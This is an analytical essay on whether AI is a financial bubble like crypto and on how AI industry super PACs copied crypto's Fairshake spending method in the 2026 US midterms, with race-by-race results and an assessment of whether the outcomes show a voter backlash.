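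AI shares can be overpriced even if customers stay, because share prices depend on the profits investors expect over many years. A company can lose money even as its sales rise, or make a profit but grow more slowly than its shareholders had hoped. After the dotcom bubble burst, Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value while its sales continued to rise.

Chips are one of AI companies' large costs. In *The AI that we'll have after AI*, an October 2025 post on his blog Pluralistic, Doctorow estimated that the companies needed $2 trillion in revenue to recover their existing and announced investments. He put the whole industry's revenue at $45 billion a year and said that chips last only two or three years, although the companies spread their cost over five. Nine months later, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were taking in money at more than twice that rate. But Doctorow's estimate of the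 total spent on AI had also doubled by then, from $700 billion to $1.4 trillion, so revenue growth alone isn't enough to rebut his argument.

Some of the profits that support share prices are also uncertain. When an AI company sells new shares at a higher price, companies that already own shares in it record a gain as income, though they have sold nothing. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion in non-operating income. According to an analysis quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026), such paper gains raised the earnings of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by about 12%. Higher earnings push up share prices, which can increase later paper gains.

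The process also works in reverse. OpenAI had to postpone a planned stock listing at $1 trillion or more. Its last funding round valued it at about $750 billion, and DSHR's Blog points out that if it ever sold shares at a lower price, its shareholders would have to report losses and their own shares could fall further. This looks a little like Terra and Luna, which fell together because each depended on confidence in the other. But Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia would still have customers for their advertising, parcel delivery and chips.

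Share prices did fall that autumn. The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months…* (2026) that the Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on November 5, 2026 and ended about 12% below its October record. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), found investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction, all of which can worry people even when an industry has plenty of customers.

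### What each bubble leaves behind

In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, Doctorow (2023) was sure that AI was a bubble but was more interested in what would remain after it burst. In San Francisco after the dotcom crash, he saw a startup founder on the sidewalk selling office chairs for $50 each and servers for $250. He thought the young people from art schools and humanities courses who had learned to program at investors' expense were far more valuable than this equipment. WorldCom, a telecoms company brought down by fraud, left fiber-optic cable that people still use. He expected crypto to leave "bad digital art and worse Austrian economics", along with a few programmers trained in Rust, a secure programming language.

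Crypto left behind some useful power connections and experience in running large numbers of chips, though this was not what web3 had promised. CoreWeave's business grew out of crypto mining, and AI companies now use sites that miners developed.

Doctorow was skeptical about the large AI models, which are expensive to run even for someone who buys them cheaply from a bankrupt company. He thought some uses, such as game art or help with cheating on homework, would bring in little money, while others, such as reading X-rays, were so risky that a person would have to check everything, and AI would then raise costs instead of cutting them. He couldn't think of a use that was both lucrative and tolerant of mistakes. Programming seems to be one, at least where developers can test the code before anyone relies on it, and many developers now pay for AI.

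By late 2025 he expected the crash to leave cheap chips, skilled statisticians and free models that run on ordinary computers. He wouldn't be surprised if none of the giant models stayed online. His example of what could survive was a button-sized voice assistant that explains what is wrong with a dishwasher. It runs on a chip that costs a few dollars and needs no internet connection. The models and skills could last for years, but the cheap chips would be of little lasting use if, as he says, they wear out in two or three.

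Doctorow (2026) still expects a crash. In *AI solipsists and AI cynics*, he argues that people can think AI is a good investment without thinking that it works, as long as they believe that salesmen can persuade employers to replace workers with it and that they can sell their investments before those employers want their money back. This may describe some investors. It would explain the whole boom better if customers were already leaving in large numbers, but revenue up to July 2026 showed no sign of that.

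Others expect the AI bubble to end differently from crypto's. Platformer's *We may now know what kind of AI bubble this is* advises readers to "think railroads, not crypto". Many American railroads went bankrupt in the nineteenth century, but trains kept running on their tracks under new owners. Clark, in *A New Bubble Is Forming for AI Startups*, also expects no "crypto-like pop".

Sloan reports that crypto start-ups raised nearly $50 billion in 2021 and 2022 combined, then less than $10 billion in 2023, and that NFT sales dropped by more than 90% from their peak. As a rough comparison, AI shares had fallen much less by early December 2026, and AI companies had a product that people were paying for. A gradual decline in prices, with some bankruptcies and continued use of the models, seems more likely than a collapse like Terra's.

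An AI crash could still hurt more people. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in a day, according to Doctorow on Pluralistic. That is about seven times all the crypto losses in White's table, though Nvidia's shares later recovered and much of the money in both cases existed only on paper. Kilian reports that Doctorow warns in his 2026 book that seven AI companies make up 35% of the American stock market and that a crash would hit retirement savers who thought index funds were safe. He overstates the danger by talking of "amputating" that 35%, because the seven include Apple and Amazon, which would still sell phones and groceries. But people with pensions in index funds already own AI shares, whereas most people could avoid losing money on crypto by not buying any.

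## Did the AI industry copy crypto's political spending, and did it work?

The AI industry's largest political spending network closely copied crypto's method and shared some of its donors and staff. The candidates crypto backed did very well in 2024. In the November 2026 midterms, both industries lost most of the competitive races they spent on. But their losing candidates were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, so the results are weaker evidence of a backlash than White suggests. AI industry groups also spent millions opposing each other.

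### How the crypto method works

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections, as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Companies and very rich people have spent heavily through super PACs since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). They also use "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without disclosing their donors.

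Crypto companies pool their money in Fairshake, a network of PACs that includes Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supports Democrats. White told Duran that the PACs' ads rarely mention crypto, or even finance or technology, because an ad promising to fight for the crypto industry would put voters off. The ads cover whatever is popular in the district, such as jobs. Some attack ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, while the same PACs support some of ICE's strongest backers elsewhere.

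Much of the money goes to candidates who are almost certain to win, a strategy White calls "back the winners". It gives the PACs a high success rate to advertise, and lobbyists can remind the new lawmaker of the help when a crypto bill comes up. The PACs also spend large sums against a few critics, which warns everyone else.

Crypto PACs' biggest target in 2024 was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democratic chair of the Senate Banking Committee. They spent $40 million to help his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno. White notes that the ads promised manufacturing jobs and action on illegal immigration. Brown lost, and Fairshake, one of the crypto PACs, quickly took credit. It may have deserved some, but Donald Trump carried Ohio by about eleven points, and Brown lost by fewer than four.

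Moreno joined the Banking Committee and voted for the GENIUS Act, a 2025 law that set rules for stablecoins and made them look more legitimate. He also helped write a draft of the CLARITY Act, which would make the smaller of two federal market regulators the main one for crypto. White counts at least six new pro-crypto senators and more than a dozen House members whom the industry helped elect in 2024 by spending $130 million. The spending was meant to elect members who would support such laws, but this doesn't show that it caused the GENIUS Act to pass. Trump was also pushing for pro-crypto laws, and his family sells a stablecoin.

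### What the AI industry took from it

Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. That month, Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, pointed out its resemblance to Fairshake. Both combined super PACs with nonprofits that campaign on issues. Leading the Future also planned to score candidates, as a group founded by the crypto exchange Coinbase had done. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, had been a Fairshake spokesman since 2023. Another backer, the investor Ron Conway, had given Fairshake $500,000 before angrily breaking with it over the ads against Brown.

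By early June 2026 White had relaunched her election tracker, Follow the Crypto, as Tech Influence Watch. She wrote that "the same operatives are running both campaigns", and named Vlasto and Chris Lehane. Lehane sits on Coinbase's board, helped set up Fairshake, and is now an OpenAI executive and one of the people behind Leading the Future. According to White, when someone at Coinbase doubted that a bloc of crypto voters existed, Lehane replied that they would invent one.

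Andreessen Horowitz was the largest donor on White's list at the relaunch, with $93.5 million split between crypto and AI groups. The firm's two founders gave Leading the Future $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, published in late September, likewise describes AI donors as closely following crypto's model, and puts their gifts to industry groups at more than $180 million. It also says that oil and drug companies have spent lavishly on politics for decades. The partisan arms, the scorecards and Vlasto's role suggest that AI companies copied crypto, though they could have learned to spend money on elections from those older industries.

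The AI industry's ads also resemble crypto's. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, praised a Utah candidate because he "fought back against MAGA", while another ad, in Texas, called a Republican a "MAGA warrior".

White also thinks the two industries are coordinating their spending. At the relaunch, she had found 15 races with money from both, totaling $26.5 million, a little under a third of the roughly $92 million in her state-by-state figures. In seven races, the Republican arms of Fairshake and Leading the Future had both spent money, always on the same candidate. In Illinois' 2nd District, AI money supported one candidate while crypto money attacked an opponent.

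Vlasto works for both networks, so some joint planning is likely, and it would be legal if candidates weren't involved. But two networks that like to back likely winners would often choose the same people without planning. *Big tech and crypto money is flooding the midterm elections*, which covers spending up to July 28, also reports large gifts from Andreessen Horowitz to both networks, but describes the overlap as only "a handful" of races.

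### What White's totals include

In February 2026, White reported that crypto alone had moved at least $288 million toward the midterms. By her count, contributions from people and companies in both industries rose from $408.1 million in early June to $444.8 million in late summer and $526.6 million by mid-October. Those totals measure contributions, not spending. The industries' super PACs spent about $250 million, of which about $170 million was crypto money and $79 million was AI money.

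The contribution totals cover much more than spending to advance the crypto and AI industries' agenda. In Tech Influence Watch's *Frequently asked questions*, White says that she makes "judgment calls" about which donors to include, and that she counts their ordinary gifts to parties and campaigns. Elon Musk ($85.2 million) and the trader Jeff Yass ($83.8 million) ranked just below Andreessen Horowitz on her list at the relaunch. Musk and Yass together account for about two fifths of the early June total, and both support Republican causes that have little to do with crypto or AI. White's announcement that the two industries had spent more than $400 million "to buy Congress" therefore overstates what they had spent on their own agenda.

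The totals also miss some spending. White leaves out state races, where she says AI companies have been spending heavily, because each of the 50 states has its own reporting system. She also can't count most money that donors don't have to report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

### AI money on both sides

Crypto companies mostly wanted the same laws, but the largest AI donors disagree with one another. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Vlasto has said that such a rulebook should have "strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

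The two networks fought over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, and the network's leaders said his legislation would "handcuff" the whole country's work on AI. Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores wasn't close to being the frontrunner at the time and that the attack boosted his campaign.

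By White's relaunch, Think Big had spent $6.3 million against Bores and a Public First committee had spent $3.5 million for him. After the June primary, Fortune (2026) reported totals of $8 million against him and $19 million for him, including money from other groups that favor AI safety. Stan's November figures are more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported $21.3 million for the two networks together, about $2 million less than the sum of Stan's figures.

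Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and then promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. So Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but the winning congressional candidate supported much the same policy. Public First and its allies, which backed Bores, had spent about twice as much as Leading the Future.

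Just before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that crypto's political strategy doesn't work for AI, citing the support Bores had gained since the attacks began. After the vote, a critic of the network told Axios that the backlash had brought Bores within a few thousand votes of a seat. The attacks probably made him better known, but he also had at least $15 million of spending on his side, so it is hard to tell how much of his rise came from the backlash.

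White sees the fight as commercial. In her relaunch post, she compared it to a tug-of-war between competitors, with Anthropic offering its policies, and by extension its product, as the responsible alternative to OpenAI's. She added that safety efforts like Anthropic's often serve to disadvantage competitors rather than protect the public. A company can gain from rules that its rivals find harder to follow, but White didn't name a rule that would have this effect, and a law covering all large AI developers would bind Anthropic too. A company can also seek both commercial advantage and public safety, so voters still have to judge the proposed rules on their merits.

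Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it went to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself.

### The November results

After New York, the AI networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

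In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races that had been decided by the day after the election. The side that crypto and AI groups supported lost nine of them. Across the twelve races, the groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

Most of the lost money was spent on one race in Ohio, where Brown ran again, this time for the state's other Senate seat. Crypto PACs spent $64 million to stop him, more than the industry had ever spent on a single race, but he beat the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted. AI groups spent only about $7 million on the nine losing candidates. The table lists the competitive races with AI money, using White's figures.

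| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants more regulation: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
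| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
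| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R), including an Alliance for a Better Future ad | Lost |

The AI industry spent more on South Carolina's race than on any other competitive general election. Stan gives a higher figure for that spending, $4.8 million from two super PACs linked to Leading the Future. Public First did a little better in these races than its rival, with one success each in Colorado and Nebraska.

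Fairshake nevertheless told a crypto newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races, or about 92%. White sorted the races by how close forecasters expected them to be. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. These groups total 84 wins in 92 races, which differs slightly from Fairshake's count but still gives a rate of 91%. Fairshake could have lost every competitive race and still advertised a success rate of 80%. However, about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to races its side lost.

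It did worst in November, when it lost three of its four competitive general elections. It won in Nebraska, where it spent almost $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent who had spoken well of crypto. It also won nine of the other 14 competitive races, which may all have been primaries.

### Backlash or a good year for Democrats?

White had wondered in the spring whether two defeats for crypto PACs in Illinois were the start of a voter backlash. The PACs spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton in the Democratic Senate primary and $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in a House primary. Both candidates told voters who was paying for the attacks, and both won. White thought November had brought "a clearer answer".

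The November results are harder to interpret than those in Illinois. In all nine races White listed as losses, a Democrat beat a Republican. Fairshake and its two arms had spent roughly $75 million supporting Republicans and $30 million supporting Democrats, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*. Nationally, Democrats did a bit more than four points better than public information had suggested, according to Yglesias (2026) in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*. A network that mainly backed Republicans would have done badly even if no voter had heard of it.

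Rich donors with other interests also lost. Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, reports that the candidate Elon Musk backed in Texas lost and that two billionaires lost their own races. One was Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio. Ohio voters therefore rejected two well-funded Republicans on the day they sent Brown back to the Senate. Vice President JD Vance blamed the Republican losses on the war with Iran.

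Even the AI results fit this explanation. Public First wanted the same AI policies in Colorado and Alabama, but it succeeded in Colorado by opposing a Republican and lost in Alabama supporting one.

There is better evidence that people dislike data centers. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day, according to Stan, and ballot measures have no party label. Annie Andrews, who won in South Carolina, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats in key races. That anger may well have added to a victory they would have won anyway.

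This dislike matters for the method because crypto's ads work best when nobody is talking about crypto. Few Americans own any, so an opponent gains little by raising the subject unless voters can be made angry about the money itself, as in Illinois. Data centers are large buildings that use their neighborhoods' power and water, so the other candidate can bring up AI even if an AI super PAC leaves it out of its ads.

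### Voters or legislators?

The spending has had better results in primaries, where voters can't simply choose by party. Crypto PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of that was on the winning side. In Texas' 18th District, they spent $5 million to help Christian Menefee defeat Al Green, a fellow Democrat and a critic of crypto. These results don't prove that the ads changed the outcome, since the PACs may be good at choosing candidates who would have won anyway.

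Changing election results may not be the main aim. White argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of it. In 2025, Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* similarly argued that Fairshake's victories had probably persuaded many politicians to go easy on crypto. Duran gives the example of Katie Porter, a California Democrat. Crypto PACs spent $10 million against her in a Senate primary that he thinks she would have lost anyway. When she ran for governor in 2026, she no longer criticized the industry, and a crypto billionaire supported her.

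The threat of attack ads wasn't enough to overcome objections to the CLARITY Act. The Senate blocked the bill in September 2026, when Fairshake still looked unbeatable and had plenty of money for the general election. Democrats wanted the bill to restrict the Trump family's crypto business, and banks worried about losing deposits. White had told Duran that the industry wanted a vote mainly to get Democrats on record, so it could choose which ones to target.

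The evidence that political spending worked is weaker for AI than for crypto. Soon after the first ads against Bores ran, New York's governor was reportedly considering a weaker version of his RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. The timing suggests the ads may have influenced her, but she may have had other reasons. Lasher promised to pursue the same rules even after Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores.

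White expects lawmakers to fear Fairshake less now that Brown is back. They may, but a senator in a close primary would still have reason to be careful, because the crypto PACs have roughly $90 million left of the about $260 million they had raised. Leading the Future has just over $20 million.
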